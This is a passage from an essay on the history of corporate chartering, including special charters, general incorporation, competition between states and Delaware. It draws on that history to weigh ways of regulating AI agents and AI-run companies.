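The panic of 1837 and a second slump two years later ruined many of these projects. Nine states and territories defaulted, and New York and Ohio narrowly avoided default. Voters then elected conventions to rewrite their state constitutions, and the new constitutions restricted public borrowing and special charters. Louisiana, New York, Illinois, Michigan, Maryland, Ohio and Indiana all adopted such provisions between 1845 and 1851, and each had owed more than $5 million.

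The debt crisis explains other states' bans less well. Pennsylvania had the largest debt, $33 million, and defaulted, but did not ban special charters until 1873. Mississippi and Florida also defaulted, but did not ban them until 1890 and 1900. California had no canal debts, but put a ban in its first constitution in 1849. The crisis is therefore a good explanation for the first group of constitutional bans, mostly in the North and Midwest, but it cannot explain the earliest general laws, because New York passed its law for manufacturers 26 years before the panic.

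### Did states compete their way out of special charters?

Butler assumes that legislators do not give up a valuable power voluntarily. He treats each legislature as a monopolist selling charters for votes, influence or money. Early general laws are consistent with this account because they offered poor terms. Small firms took the restricted charter available to anyone, while large firms, which needed more capital or wanted to protect their directors from creditors, still had to bargain for a special act. Airlines similarly sell cheap tickets with inconvenient conditions to tourists and flexible tickets to business travellers.

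According to Butler, two outside events destroyed state legislatures' monopoly on charters. Railways created a national market, and the Supreme Court decided *Paul v. Virginia* in 1869. Butler says that after the ruling a state could not keep out an out-of-state corporation engaged in interstate commerce, so a business could choose which state to get its charter from. Special charters lost most of their value once founders could get equally good terms in another state. New Jersey passed a broad general incorporation law in 1875 and was the first state to ban special charters by amending its constitution rather than replacing it. Butler takes this as the first sign of legislators themselves giving up the power to grant special charters.

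Butler's account of why legislators clung to special charters is persuasive, but *Paul* gives weak support to the rest of his argument. The decision upheld Virginia's restrictions on an out-of-state insurance company, and later lawyers inferred from it the limit on state power that Butler needs. The dates also fit his argument poorly, since he lists nineteen states that banned special charters between 1845 and 1873, most of them before *Paul* was decided. He replies that conventions imposed those bans on unwilling legislators. That is a fair answer, but it means that competition did not end special charters in about half the states then in the union. Competition had its main effect after 1888, when New Jersey and its rivals loosened the terms of their general laws.

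Cohn combines competition with the debt crisis in a tipping model, in which each state's decision changes what is best for its neighbours:

1. Before the crisis, legislators everywhere gain more from controlling charters than from opening them to all.
2. The crisis reduces that gain in the states with the worst debts and brings public anger, so those states switch.
3. Businesses in neighbouring states can now move across the border to incorporate, and their legislators switch to keep them.
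4. Each switch puts pressure on further neighbours until every state has changed.

To test the model, Cohn followed 44 states from 1840 to 1915 and estimated the rate at which the remaining states switched. States with at least one neighbour that had already switched did so at about six times the rate of states with none. States with more manufacturing firms also switched faster, but the number of firms in neighbouring states made no clear difference. Cohn concludes that legislators were trying to keep businesses in their states rather than attract them from elsewhere.

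Cohn describes the dates as the years when states first allowed general incorporation, but most are the years when states banned special charters in their constitutions. This is a serious error. New York is listed under 1846 and New Jersey under 1875, although New York had passed a general law in 1811 and New Jersey in 1816. The model also assumes that no state had a general law before the panic. The dates are still useful as a measure of how the bans spread.

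The neighbour effect is also weaker than Cohn's text suggests. Cohn repeatedly reports ratios as percentage increases, so a rate 6.13 times as high becomes a rise of 613 per cent instead of 513. More importantly, the estimated effect shrinks by about 9 per cent a year. If the years are counted from 1840, it would disappear by about 1860, and 31 of the 44 states acted after that. Neighbouring states may also have resembled each other simply because delegates writing a new constitution often copied clauses from a nearby state's.

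### The states that held out

Hilt searched each state's session laws and codes up to 1860 for general laws that let manufacturers incorporate by filing. This was difficult because legislatures called the new bodies anything from "joint stock companies" to "private associations and partnerships". His corrected list falls into four periods.

| Period | First general laws for manufacturers, including replacements for repealed ones |
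|---|---|
| 1811–24 | New York (1811), Ohio (1812), New Jersey (1816), Illinois (1824); the last three later repealed |
| 1836–37 | Pennsylvania (1836), Connecticut and Michigan (1837) |
| 1846–49 | Ohio and New Jersey (1846), Georgia and Iowa (1847), Louisiana (1848), Wisconsin, Illinois and Missouri (1849) |
| 1850–59 | California and Tennessee (1850), Arkansas, Vermont and Massachusetts (1851), Alabama, Florida, Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina (1852), Kentucky and Virginia (1854), Mississippi (1857), Minnesota (1858), Kansas Territory (1859) |

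About 30 per cent of Americans lived in a place with a general incorporation law in 1845, and more than 90 per cent did by 1860.

Hilt then asked what distinguished the states that adopted a law before 1860 from those that did not. His sample has 29 states, five of which had not adopted one by then: Maine, New Hampshire, Rhode Island, Delaware and South Carolina. He used the 1840 census, taken before most of the laws, and counts of special charters compiled by Richard Sylla and Robert Wright. He estimated how much each characteristic changed the probability of adoption, holding the others constant and comparing states only within the same region.

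Larger states were more likely to adopt general incorporation. On Hilt's fullest estimate, doubling a state's area raised the probability by about 13 percentage points. States on the Atlantic coast were much less likely to adopt it, as were states with more people in farming or commerce. Each additional percentage point of the population in farming lowered the probability by five percentage points. Hilt suggests that merchants who borrowed on their personal credit feared competition for loans from companies with limited liability. States with more newspapers per head were more likely to adopt general incorporation, while slavery made no clear difference.

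With only five holdouts and nearly a dozen characteristics, these estimates could have been quite different if one state had acted differently. A simpler comparison is more revealing. By 1840, the states that held out had granted about 12 special charters per 10,000 inhabitants, compared with about five in the states that adopted general laws. Founders in Maine or Rhode Island did without a general law because their legislators approved nearly everyone who asked for a charter.

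Hilt thinks competition may have contributed to this. Legislators in small states knew that investors could easily invest across the border, and granting special charters freely helped to keep them. If so, competition before 1860 delayed general laws in some states, whereas Butler and Cohn expect it to have hastened the end of special chartering. The finding also supports the favouritism explanation, because where legislators refused few applicants, a charter was not much of a favour and reformers had less to complain about.

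### Too many bills

The legal historian Lawrence Friedman thought legislatures switched to general incorporation mainly because individual charters took up too much of their time. According to Butler, every state constitutional convention between the late 1840s and 1870 discussed the burden of special acts on legislators and on the budget.

But legislators had an easier remedy than giving up their power to approve charters. Many legislatures put the standard terms in a single statute, as Massachusetts had in 1809, and let new charters refer to it. Wright (2010), in *Rise of the Corporation Nation*, adds that legislators copied earlier charters and had blank forms drawn up. These methods saved time on each charter, and the number of charters then rose. Butler suspects that legislators intended this increase.

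He also points out that New York's legislature was hardly overwhelmed when the state restricted special charters in 1846. It had passed only nine special acts for manufacturers in the previous six years, while dozens of other manufacturers had used the general law. Manufacturers were only part of its work, and banks and railways took more time. Still, legislators seem to have coped with the growing number of charters by examining each one less, which kept the system going but removed much of the reason for requiring their approval.

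Of the four explanations, favouritism and the debt crisis best account for the bans of the 1840s and 1850s, because conventions imposed those bans on legislators who wanted to keep their power. Complaints about wasted time helped the reformers' case. Competition more convincingly explains why later general laws became so permissive. War was the most direct cause of the earliest laws. Trade restrictions from 1807 cut off British goods, and New York, which had chartered only three manufacturers before 1809, chartered 25 in the next two years. The legislature passed its general law in 1811, during that rush.

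### Special charters by the thousand

Most of the growth in American corporations before the Civil War came through special acts rather than general laws. Wright counted 319 business corporations chartered in America before 1801, all but 29 of them from 1790 onwards. Wright's *Early U.S. Business Corporations as Republics* puts the number chartered by special act between 1790 and 1860 at over 22,000, and the number formed under general laws at "some thousands". If general laws had caused the growth, the national totals should have been low before those laws and risen soon afterwards, but they do not show this pattern.

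These figures count charters, and some chartered companies never opened for business. Some companies formed by filing never opened either, so this does not explain the difference.

Founders often preferred a special act even where they could file instead.

| Place and period | By special act | Under general law |
|---|---|---|
| New York, manufacturers, 1811–48 | 150 | 353 |
| Wisconsin, businesses, 1848–71 | 1,130 | 143 |
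| New Jersey, businesses, 1858–75 | 1,455 | 361 |
| New England, businesses, 1863–75 | 2,390 | 2,185 |

The New York figures are sums from a yearly table in Lamoreaux's *Manufacturing companies chartered in New York*. The others come from Butler, who took those for New England from the economist William Kessler. About 64 per cent of New England's manufacturing and mining companies used the general laws, nearly all of them in Connecticut and Massachusetts. The terms of a general law evidently affected whether founders used it. Wisconsin's made directors personally liable in ways that special charters did not, so founders who could get a special act had good reason to do so.

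New York's yearly figures help separate the effect of the law from the effect of demand, because the terms for forming a company under the 1811 act stayed much the same while the number of new companies rose and fell. In 1814, when war with Britain kept out foreign cloth, founders formed 39 companies under the act, and 33 of them made textiles. British goods returned after the peace. Filing was still easy, but hardly anybody wanted to start a textile mill, and only one company formed in 1819 and one in 1820. The number recovered to 20 in 1836 and fell to zero in 1843.

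Evans found similar swings in eight states between 1800 and 1875. Incorporations rose and fell in three long waves, ending around 1821, 1843 and 1861, and turnpike and manufacturing companies accounted for most of the variation. His Ohio figures are especially useful because the state's 1851 constitution ended special acts for businesses and the legislature passed a comprehensive general law the next year.

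| Year | Ohio business incorporations | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1848 | 80 | Special act |
| 1849 | 103 | Special act |
| 1850 | 192 | Special act |
| 1851 | 170 | Special act |
| 1856 | 64 | General law |
| 1857 | 47 | General law |
| 1861 | 25 | General law |
| 1865 | 358 | General law |
| 1872 | 401 | General law |

No figures survive in print for 1852 to 1855. When the series resumes, founders were forming far fewer companies by filing than the legislature had recently been chartering. The main reason is that the turnpike boom, which accounted for 148 of the 192 charters in 1850, was ending. The Civil War then reduced the numbers further. The jump in 1865 was mostly a rush into mining.

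The general law mattered more in the long run. Ohio's legislature never approved more than 192 businesses in a year, while the Secretary of State recorded more than twice that many in 1872 and just over 1,000 in 1899. Legislators could perhaps have passed a thousand charters a year by approving every form they received, but their role would then have been clerical. General laws removed a possible limit on the number of companies, and the number formed then depended mainly on how many people had a business worth starting.

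This makes it hard to use American figures to test whether fees and capital requirements limit numbers, as some supporters of AI-run companies expect them to. Wars and booms changed the totals far more than any change in the law. Hilt also warns that comparisons between states will understate the effect of general laws, because states without one were unusually generous with special charters.

### Germany after 1870

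Germany is a clearer test because it replaced state approval with registration almost all at once. Prussia, the largest German state, had required government permission for each share company since the first half of the nineteenth century. Its officials refused some applications and approved only a few hundred companies before 1870. In June 1870 the North German Confederation abolished the requirement, and the new German Empire soon applied the law throughout its territory. Founders could now form a company by meeting set rules, such as finding subscribers for all the capital and appointing a supervisory board, and then registering.

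German economic historians usually cite a count of about 200 new share companies in 1871, about 480 in 1872 and about 240 in 1873. Many of these companies had little real business and sold shares to the public at inflated prices. The stock market in Vienna crashed in May 1873, and Berlin's followed that autumn. Under the same law, the number of new companies fell to about 90 in 1874 and to around 40 per year later in the decade.

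The timing suggests that registration made the boom larger. But Prussia and its allies had also just defeated France and were receiving an indemnity of five billion francs, much of which reached investors as governments repaid their debts. An approval requirement also does little to restrain a boom if the officials share the public's optimism. Austria kept individual approval, but its officials licensed about a thousand share companies between 1867 and 1873, and the crash began in Vienna.

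The German government responded with stricter conditions but did not bring back individual approval. A law of 1884 required at least five founders and, in most cases, shares of at least 1,000 marks, which kept out many small savers. Founders had to disclose what they were selling to the company and at what price, and they were personally liable for false statements. In many cases independent examiners had to check the formation. About 70 companies formed in 1885, less than half the previous year's number, but more than 350 formed in 1889. The law may have discouraged founders for a few years, though the economy was also weak in the mid-1880s. The law did not hold numbers down once business recovered, and it was designed more to prevent fraudulent companies than to limit the number of companies.

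### How many approvals a year?

In Evans's figures, the most special acts any legislature passed in one year was 192, in Ohio in 1850. Another legislature may have passed more in a later year, but even several times as many would make little difference to the following comparison.

Some AI systems can divide a task among about 100 sub-agents, each a further instance that does part of the work. If each sub-agent needed its own approval, as each corporation once did, the first task would use more than half of Ohio's approvals for the year, and the second would exceed the total. All 22,000 special charters granted from 1790 to 1860 would cover 220 tasks. A firm that ran 1,000 such tasks in a day would start 100,000 instances, and a legislature working at Ohio's pace would need more than 500 years to approve them.

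Full-time officials would be faster than legislators, but still too slow. An official who spent ten minutes on each instance would need nearly 17 hours to review 100 of them, for a task that might take less than an hour. Software could check each instance in a fraction of a second, but it would have to apply rules that somebody had already written, so its approval would be closer to general incorporation than to a special charter.

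Approving each AI agent instance individually is therefore impractical at any meaningful scale. Legislatures did not quite do this with corporations either. When Maine's legislators chartered a cotton mill, they did not approve each weaver, and a sub-agent that exists for twenty minutes to compare prices is more like a weaver than a mill.

By contrast, an agency could handle the number of applications if it approved developers and models. If fifty developers each released four advanced models a year, the agency would have 200 decisions to make, about as many as Ohio's legislators made in 1850 alongside all their other work. With a permanent staff, it could examine each application far more closely than they did. It would need a threshold, since people also make thousands of small modified versions of existing models. Each decision would matter more than a charter did, because a mistake would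 affect every instance of the model, and approving a model would not settle what a particular user might do with it. These are reasons to think carefully about what the agency should examine.

AI-run companies fall in between. A state could examine a few hundred a year one by one, but not the hundreds of thousands that might apply if agents did the paperwork and registration cost little. The state has more control over the number of companies than over the number of agent instances, because it can require capital or a bond and limit how many companies one person may form. It can also make applicants wait. A backlog delays business but doesn't let unapproved companies operate, whereas an agent awaiting approval may already be running.

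Nineteenth-century legislators found ways to pass more charters, so a limit on the number they could pass was not why they gave up individual approval. In many states, they stopped only when voters or a convention took the power away. An agency that approved models or AI-run companies could keep up with its applications and still fail in the same way, by approving standard ones without reading them and saving its attention for applicants with influence.

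## What happened to the limits written into early incorporation laws

When legislators stopped approving corporations one by one, they tried to keep control through the limits Brandeis described on a corporation's capital, purpose and duration. By the 1930s the leading industrial states had removed most of these limits from their statutes. If states removed them because companies could incorporate somewhere with looser rules, conditions on AI-run companies could fail the same way. But if legislators dropped the limits because they did more harm than good, better-chosen conditions might last.

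### The usual limits

*Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age* (Lamoreaux, 2023) compares the general incorporation laws for manufacturers in seven industrial states. Many legislators feared that wealthy businesses would gain most from open incorporation, so they tried to keep any one company from growing too large. The table shows each state's limits on how much capital a company could raise and how long it could exist.

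| State | Mid-century law | Law of the 1870s | First modern law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 1851: $200,000; no time limit | 1870: $500,000; no time limit | 1903: neither limit |
| New York | 1848: no cap; 50 years | 1875: $2 million; 50 years | 1890: no cap; 50 years |
| New Jersey | 1849: no cap; 50 years | 1875: no cap; 50 years | 1896: neither limit |
| Pennsylvania | 1849: no cap; 20 years | 1874: $5 million; no time limit | 1933: neither limit |
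| Ohio | 1846: $200,000; 40 years | 1879: neither limit | 1929: neither limit |
| Illinois | 1857: $500,000; 50 years | 1872: no cap; 99 years | 1919: neither limit |
| California | 1853: no cap; 50 years | 1870: no cap; 50 years | 1931: neither limit |

Some states added limits while others dropped them. New York and Pennsylvania had no cap on capital in the late 1840s but had one by the mid-1870s, while Ohio had dropped its cap by 1852. Most of these states also capped borrowing, usually at the amount of the company's capital, so a company that had raised $100,000 from shareholders could borrow no more than another $100,000.

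Some early laws limited corporate property. According to *Corporations and American Democracy* (Lamoreaux and Novak, 2017), New York's 1784 law for churches capped each church's rental income at £1,200 a year, and its 1806 law for medical societies limited a local society to $1,000 of property. Michigan's 1850 constitution forbade corporations to acquire more land than their business needed.

Purpose limits became stricter in some places after the Civil War. Pennsylvania's 1874 constitution confined corporations to the business their charters expressly authorized. Wyoming's 1889 constitution barred a corporation from engaging in "more than one general line or department of business".

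The limit that mattered most to big business was usually unwritten. Under the common law, a corporation had only the powers the state had granted it and those it needed to carry out its main purpose. Judges did not think a manufacturer needed to own shares in other companies, so it could not buy them unless a statute allowed it. A merger required every shareholder's consent, so one person with ten shares could block it or demand a high price for agreeing.

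### How courts enforced purpose limits

A company that went beyond its purpose acted *ultra vires*, and three kinds of people could challenge it in court. A shareholder could ask a judge to stop the act. Someone the company sued on a contract could argue that the company never had the power to make it. The state's attorney general could bring a *quo warranto* suit, which required the company to show what authority it had to act and could end in the loss of its charter.

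The contract rule could produce odd results. The Central Transportation Company, which owned railway sleeping cars, leased its whole business to its competitor Pullman for 99 years, and Pullman later stopped paying the rent. In 1891 the United States Supreme Court held that Central had lacked the power to lease away its business, so the lease was void and Central could not collect the rent. Pullman eventually had to pay for property it had kept, but the purpose limit had helped it escape its bargain with a smaller company. In Britain, the House of Lords ruled in 1875 that a company formed to make railway carriages was not bound by its contract to finance a railway in Belgium, even if every shareholder had approved it.

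Suits by the state were more effective. An attorney general had to prove only that a company had joined a combination when its charter did not allow it, not that the combination had raised prices. In 1889 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against the Chicago Gas Trust Company because owning shares in other gas companies was not a lawful purpose. But somebody had to notice the breach and sue. Legislators assumed that the threat of dissolution and personal liability for officers would keep companies within the law.

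Founders escaped the limits more simply by describing the business so broadly that almost nothing fell outside it. Delaware's 1899 law already allowed nearly any lawful business. British lawyers wrote objects clauses dozens of paragraphs long, until Parliament provided in 2006 that a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles restrict them.

Purpose limits often penalized people who had dealt honestly with a company and could not easily tell what it was allowed to do, a defect unrelated to competition between states. A legislature that confined an AI-run company to selling shoes would face the same difficulty if the company ordered a van and then refused to pay because the purchase was outside its permitted purpose. A public register like the one proposed for A-corps could warn the van seller, but it would not help a pedestrian hit by the van.

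### New Jersey sells charters

Standard Oil found a way around the limit on owning shares in other companies. It had about 4 per cent of the country's oil-refining capacity in 1870. As it took over rivals, Ohio law did not let it hold their shares and made mergers difficult, especially with companies from other states. Its lawyers therefore set up a trust, in which shareholders in each refining company handed their shares to a board of trustees dominated by Standard's officers and received trust certificates in return. No company owned shares in another, but by the early 1880s the trustees controlled about 90 per cent of the industry.

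Other industries copied the trust, and state attorneys general sued. In 1892 the Ohio Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to leave its trust, but the company evaded the order. By then New Jersey had made trusts unnecessary. In 1888 and 1889 its legislature let corporations own shares in other corporations and set a routine procedure for mergers, so a single holding company could openly own a group of businesses.

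New Jersey taxed corporations on their authorized capital, so it earned money from an enormous merged company even if the company's factories were in other states. The historian Jerneck told Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, that for many years the state had drawn almost all its revenue from taxes on its largest railway company, which let it pay for schools without a property tax. According to Lamoreaux and Novak, New Jersey's income soared again as the trusts reorganized under its laws. In 1899 Delaware largely copied New Jersey's law and charged companies less. West Virginia, Maryland, Maine and New York also revised their laws to attract or keep companies.

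Woodrow Wilson became governor of New Jersey after campaigning against corporate power, and in 1913 the legislature passed seven acts, known as the Seven Sisters, that largely undid the changes of the 1880s. *Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* (2025) gives the usual account, that these acts drove corporations to Delaware. New Jersey's income from charters fell sharply and the legislature soon backed away from the acts, but the state never recovered its lead.

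Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has offered an influential explanation for why the companies didn't come back to New Jersey. A company choosing a home state wants to know that the state will not turn against it later, and New Jersey had just shown that it might. Delaware is unlikely to do so, because it is so small that it came to depend on corporate fees and because its constitution requires a two-thirds vote of both houses to change its general corporation law. In the mid-2000s, it still drew more than a quarter of its revenue from companies, according to *Algorithmic Entities*.

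### Why one state's strict law could be avoided

None of this would have worked without the internal affairs rule, under which a company's internal governance follows the law of the place where it was formed. The rule is sensible because if a company had shareholders in thirty states and each state applied its own law on electing directors, nobody could be sure who the directors were.

But the rule also let founders choose their own restrictions. Suppose that the owners of an Ohio soap company wanted to control its three largest rivals in 1895, when Ohio still did not let one corporation own shares in another. They could proceed as follows:

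1. They form a New Jersey corporation, which needs no factory there.
2. The New Jersey corporation gives its own shares to the owners of all four soap companies in exchange for theirs.
3. The four companies go on making soap in Ohio and obey Ohio's law as before.
4. If somebody objects that a corporation may not own shares, the New Jersey corporation replies that its power to own them comes from New Jersey.

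The same thing happened to a capital requirement in Europe. In the 1990s a Danish couple wanted to trade in Denmark through a limited company without putting up the 200,000 kroner that Danish law required. They formed a company called Centros in Britain, which had no minimum for private companies, and applied to register a Danish branch. Danish officials refused because the company did no business in Britain. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that they had to register the branch. Founders elsewhere in the European Union then set up tens of thousands of British companies, many of them to operate in Germany. In 2008 Germany, whose standard limited company required €25,000 of capital, introduced a form that needs only one euro.

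Minimum capital is one of the main conditions proposed for AI-run companies. The history of *Centros* suggests that a legislature should require it of every AI-run company that does business in its territory, not only of those formed there. An EU country might not be allowed to impose this on a company from another member state, so the requirement would have to come from the EU.

### Was there a race to the bottom?

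Lamoreaux disputes Justice Brandeis's view that New Jersey and its imitators forced the industrial states to drop their limits. States in a race should have copied New Jersey quickly, but four of the seven states in the table waited three or four decades to write a modern law. By 1903, fifteen years after New Jersey's first act, only thirteen states had made mergers easier and only six let corporations own shares in other corporations. Twenty-two still limited how long a company could last, twenty-one regulated borrowing and seven capped capital. The new laws kept many protections for shareholders, and several still held shareholders liable for unpaid wages. Lamoreaux prefers the historian Harwell Wells's explanation that most states were modernizing laws written for much smaller businesses.

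The slow pace is good evidence against a general race among the states, but weaker evidence that the old limits still worked. A state could leave a cap in its statute for decades because the companies it was meant to restrain had already incorporated in New Jersey. It made little difference to the trusts whether six states or forty allowed holding companies, as long as one did and the others recognized them. Brandeis was therefore wrong to suggest that rivalry explains the loosening everywhere, but right that a state could no longer restrain companies just by keeping its own limits.

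### The dispute over Delaware

The modern argument concerns shareholders more than monopoly. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates the stock market, revived it in 1974 in *Federalism and Corporate Law*. Managers usually choose the state in which they propose to incorporate a company. Cary argued that Delaware therefore wrote its law, and its judges interpreted it, to please managers even when this harmed shareholders. He called the result a "race for the bottom" and wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

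Ralph Winter, then a Yale law professor, replied in 1977 that managers also have to please investors. If Delaware's law let managers plunder a company, investors would pay less for its shares. The company would find it harder to raise money, and a rival could buy it cheaply and replace the managers. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore choose a state whose law investors trusted. Romano developed this argument and in 1993 called competition between states "the genius of American corporate law".

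Researchers have used share prices to test the two views. Romano found in 1985 that prices tended to rise around the time companies moved their incorporation to another state, often Delaware. This counts against the idea that shareholders expected to lose, but many companies moved because they were planning acquisitions or other changes, and investors may have been responding to those. In 2001 Robert Daines reported that Delaware companies were worth about 5 per cent more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996, on his main estimate. In 2004 Guhan Subramanian found that this difference came from smaller companies and had disappeared after 1996.

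Other findings are less favourable to the competition. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that states with more laws protecting managers from hostile takeovers kept more of their local companies. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2002 that most states were not competing, because they earned little from charters and made no serious effort to attract them. Overall, the evidence shows neither the serious harm to shareholders that Cary feared from incorporation in Delaware nor a large benefit, and managers seem to have got some of the protection from takeovers that they wanted.

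The contest between states intensified after January 2024, when a Delaware judge ruled for a Tesla shareholder and cancelled Elon Musk's pay package, which was then worth about $56 billion. Musk urged companies to leave Delaware, and Tesla's shareholders voted that June to move its incorporation to Texas. Delaware responded in March 2025 with a law that made it easier for directors and controlling shareholders to defend their deals in court, and harder for shareholders to obtain company records. The governor signed it about five weeks after it was introduced. In May, Texas let listed companies bar shareholders with less than 3 per cent of the shares from suing on the company's behalf. Tesla quickly adopted that threshold, which for a company of its size meant a stake worth tens of billions of dollars. Nevada also narrowed the duties of controlling shareholders that year.

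Delaware's Supreme Court restored Musk's pay in December 2025 and upheld the new Delaware law early in 2026. Verstein (2025), in *The Corporate Census*, asks whether Nevada and Texas are ending Delaware's long lead. All three legislatures moved towards fewer shareholder suits. That fits Cary's account of whom states try to please, but Winter could still be proved right if investors pay less for shares in companies that accept the new rules.

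The larger problem for AI-run companies is that nearly all this research measures effects on shareholders, not on strangers. A law that leaves a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot without compensation might raise the share price of the company operating the robot.

### LoPucki's argument about software

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, makes this problem the basis of *Algorithmic Entities*. He defines an algorithmic entity as a company whose decisions a computer program makes with no human taking part. His argument that competition would defeat attempts to restrict such companies has four steps:

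1. A program can control most kinds of company in most countries, directly or through people who merely carry out its instructions.
2. A company can incorporate almost anywhere, do business almost anywhere else, and change its home when the law changes.
3. The law of its home decides far more than how directors and shareholders treat one another. It also decides who may form a company, whether a human must take part, and what the police can learn about the owner.
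4. A government that tightened these rules would lose fees, while founders who wanted the old rules would buy their companies from another government.

LoPucki argues that because regulation restricts, the jurisdiction that restricts least wins a competition to sell it. The natural result, in his view, is no meaningful law at all, rather than the best or the worst law. He therefore rejects Bayern's assurance that legislatures could simply amend the statutes that make memberless companies possible, because if a single legislature did so, founders would go elsewhere.

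Laws for blockchain-based organizations offer an early test. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, keeps its rules in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that execute automatically. Vermont passed a law for blockchain-based companies in 2018. In 2021 Wyoming, the least populous state, let DAOs register as limited liability companies and describe themselves as "algorithmically managed". Tennessee and Utah passed DAO laws over the next two years, as did the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, in 2022.

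The list partly fits LoPucki's theory. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands are small jurisdictions where registration fees matter, and others followed quickly. But both imposed conditions. Wyoming required that people be able to update the smart contracts, which rules out a program that nobody can change, and it required an agent in the state to receive legal papers. The Marshall Islands requires its registry to identify anyone who holds a quarter or more of an organization's voting rights. A founder could avoid that by spreading the votes among five people, but might then have to share control with them.

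Argentina fits this pattern less well because, with more than 45 million people, it could never pay for much of its government with registration fees. President Milei hopes to attract an industry, which gives him reason to be permissive but also to worry about the country's reputation. His bill reportedly requires a human promoter with unlimited liability, which is stricter than the rules for an ordinary American limited liability company.

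So far, competition has produced new legal forms with conditions attached, not an absence of law. LoPucki could reply that the conditions matter little as long as anyone who dislikes Wyoming's terms for DAOs can form an ordinary company there and let software run it.

His prediction about Congress was less accurate. He cited an estimate that a bill to make companies identify their beneficial owners had a 1 per cent chance of passing, and doubted that it could overcome the industry's opposition. Congress overcame both that opposition and the competition for charters in January 2021, when it passed a version of the bill, the Corporate Transparency Act. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States.

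### Terms of entry

A company can choose where to incorporate more freely than where its customers live, and American states used this as leverage against the New Jersey corporations. Under *Paul v. Virginia*, which the Supreme Court reaffirmed in 1888, states could exclude an out-of-state corporation or admit it on whatever terms they thought proper, as long as they did not interfere with interstate commerce.

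They made use of this power. Arkansas's constitution of 1874 gave out-of-state corporations no greater powers than its own corporations had. All seven states in the table had rules of this kind by the end of the century. Lamoreaux describes several penalties:

- Oklahoma could treat an unregistered corporation's contracts with its citizens as void and bar it from the state's courts.
- Massachusetts made officers personally liable for the company's debts if they knowingly filed false statements.
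- Pennsylvania could fine or imprison people who did business on behalf of an unregistered corporation.
- Arkansas, Illinois, Missouri, Texas and Wisconsin required a sworn statement that the company belonged to no trust.

These terms worked best on companies that had something to lose in the state, and less well on holding companies. The New Jersey corporation in the soap example needs no office in Ohio because the four Ohio companies do all the business there, and owning their shares did not usually count as doing business. Standard Oil reorganized under a New Jersey holding company in 1899 and kept control of its businesses across the country until a federal antitrust case broke it up. The Supreme Court also limited the states' power in 1914, when it struck down a South Dakota law that closed the state's courts to unregistered companies engaged in interstate trade.

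LoPucki accepts that a government can seize local assets and set conditions for doing business, but he thinks existing rules of this kind would have little effect on an algorithmic entity. California, for example, applies parts of its own law to some companies incorporated elsewhere that operate mainly in California, but those parts concern shareholders' meetings and the election of directors. A company run by software can hold whatever meetings the law requires. Delaware's rules on disclosing the owner would still apply.

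This is a good criticism of the rules legislators have written, but they could write others. Since 2022 Britain has required foreign companies that own land there to register their beneficial owners, and a company that does not comply can't ordinarily sell the land. Legislators could similarly require any AI-run company that sells to the public to name a responsible human and carry insurance, wherever it is incorporated. Under *Centros*, some European governments could not do this alone. An American state would have to avoid discriminating against interstate trade, while a national legislature has more freedom.

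Congress has used that freedom to regulate particular subjects, such as the sale of shares to the public, while leaving the creation of companies to the states. It seriously debated a federal incorporation law in the early twentieth century, but according to Hamill, the states' control was too entrenched by then. National rules for AI-run companies could likewise leave Delaware free to register them, as long as the rules applied to every such company that did business in the country.

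A California case shows how this can work even on an organization that isn't registered anywhere. The founders of a cryptocurrency trading service transferred it to a body called Ooki DAO, apparently hoping to keep it out of regulators' reach. In 2023 a federal court treated the DAO as a legal person that could be sued, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website taken down. The order also applied to any firm that hosted the site or registered its domain name. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so the case is better evidence that a court will act than that it can collect the money.

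### What an agent needs from somewhere

*Algorithmic Entities* lists what a business run by software needs besides a legal entity: the program, a computer to run it on, internet access and a way to pay for them. It also needs customers. A government might be able to regulate the business through any of these, but some are much easier to control than others.

Computing power resembles a factory when an agent needs a lot of it. LoPucki estimated in 2018 that a computer that could run Watson, IBM's question-answering system, might cost between $500,000 and $1 million, while a program that managed vending machines could run on one costing a few hundred dollars. A government could require large data centres to refuse customers who could not name a responsible human, but it could not realistically impose the same check on every home computer. As cheap hardware improved, more capable agents would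 be able to avoid the check.

Payment services are closer to the officers and agents whom Pennsylvania threatened with prison. A bank can lose its licence, and a court can punish its staff, so it has reason to ask who controls a company. But banks' checks can fail. LoPucki describes an experiment published in 2011 by the political scientist J. C. Sharman, who formed a Nevada corporation whose papers did not mention him. The company then obtained an account at one of the five largest American banks, using an ordinary scan of a driving licence that showed an old address. An AI agent can also use cryptocurrency instead of a bank, although it may still need a supervised exchange to turn its earnings into dollars.

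Business customers would provide the strongest means of enforcement. A hospital or an airline could lose its own licence for using an unregistered agent, and its auditors could check whether it had used one. People buying a cheap service online would be less likely to ask who ran it, so a rule would have to bind the platforms, app stores and card companies they used to find and pay for it.

Countries could also compete by loosening controls on computing power. A government that wanted data centres might promise not to ask who used them, much as New Jersey promised not to ask what its corporations owned. But New Jersey needed only paperwork to issue another charter, whereas a large data centre costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and depends on chips that few companies can make. Its owner also cannot move it abroad when the law changes. Competition would therefore weaken controls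 on computing power more slowly than it weakened controls on incorporation, at least for agents that still need a data centre.

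## Whether controls applied after creation have worked

Because founders could choose the state with the easiest incorporation law, other governments had to control companies that already existed. They punished companies for what they did, tried to find out who owned them, and made registration more expensive or removed companies from the register. Each approach has a possible equivalent for AI agents.

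### Suits to take away charters

A state that creates a corporation can ask a court to dissolve it. New York's attorney general did this to the North River Sugar Refining Company, whose owners had handed their shares to the board of the sugar trust. Henry Havemeyer had organized the trust in 1887 from most of the country's large refineries. In 1890 New York's highest court upheld a judgment dissolving the company because it had given up control of its business to outsiders, which its charter did not allow.

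The refiners reorganized within months as the American Sugar Refining Company of New Jersey. In 1892 the new company bought four competitors in Philadelphia, which gave it about 98 per cent of the country's refining capacity.

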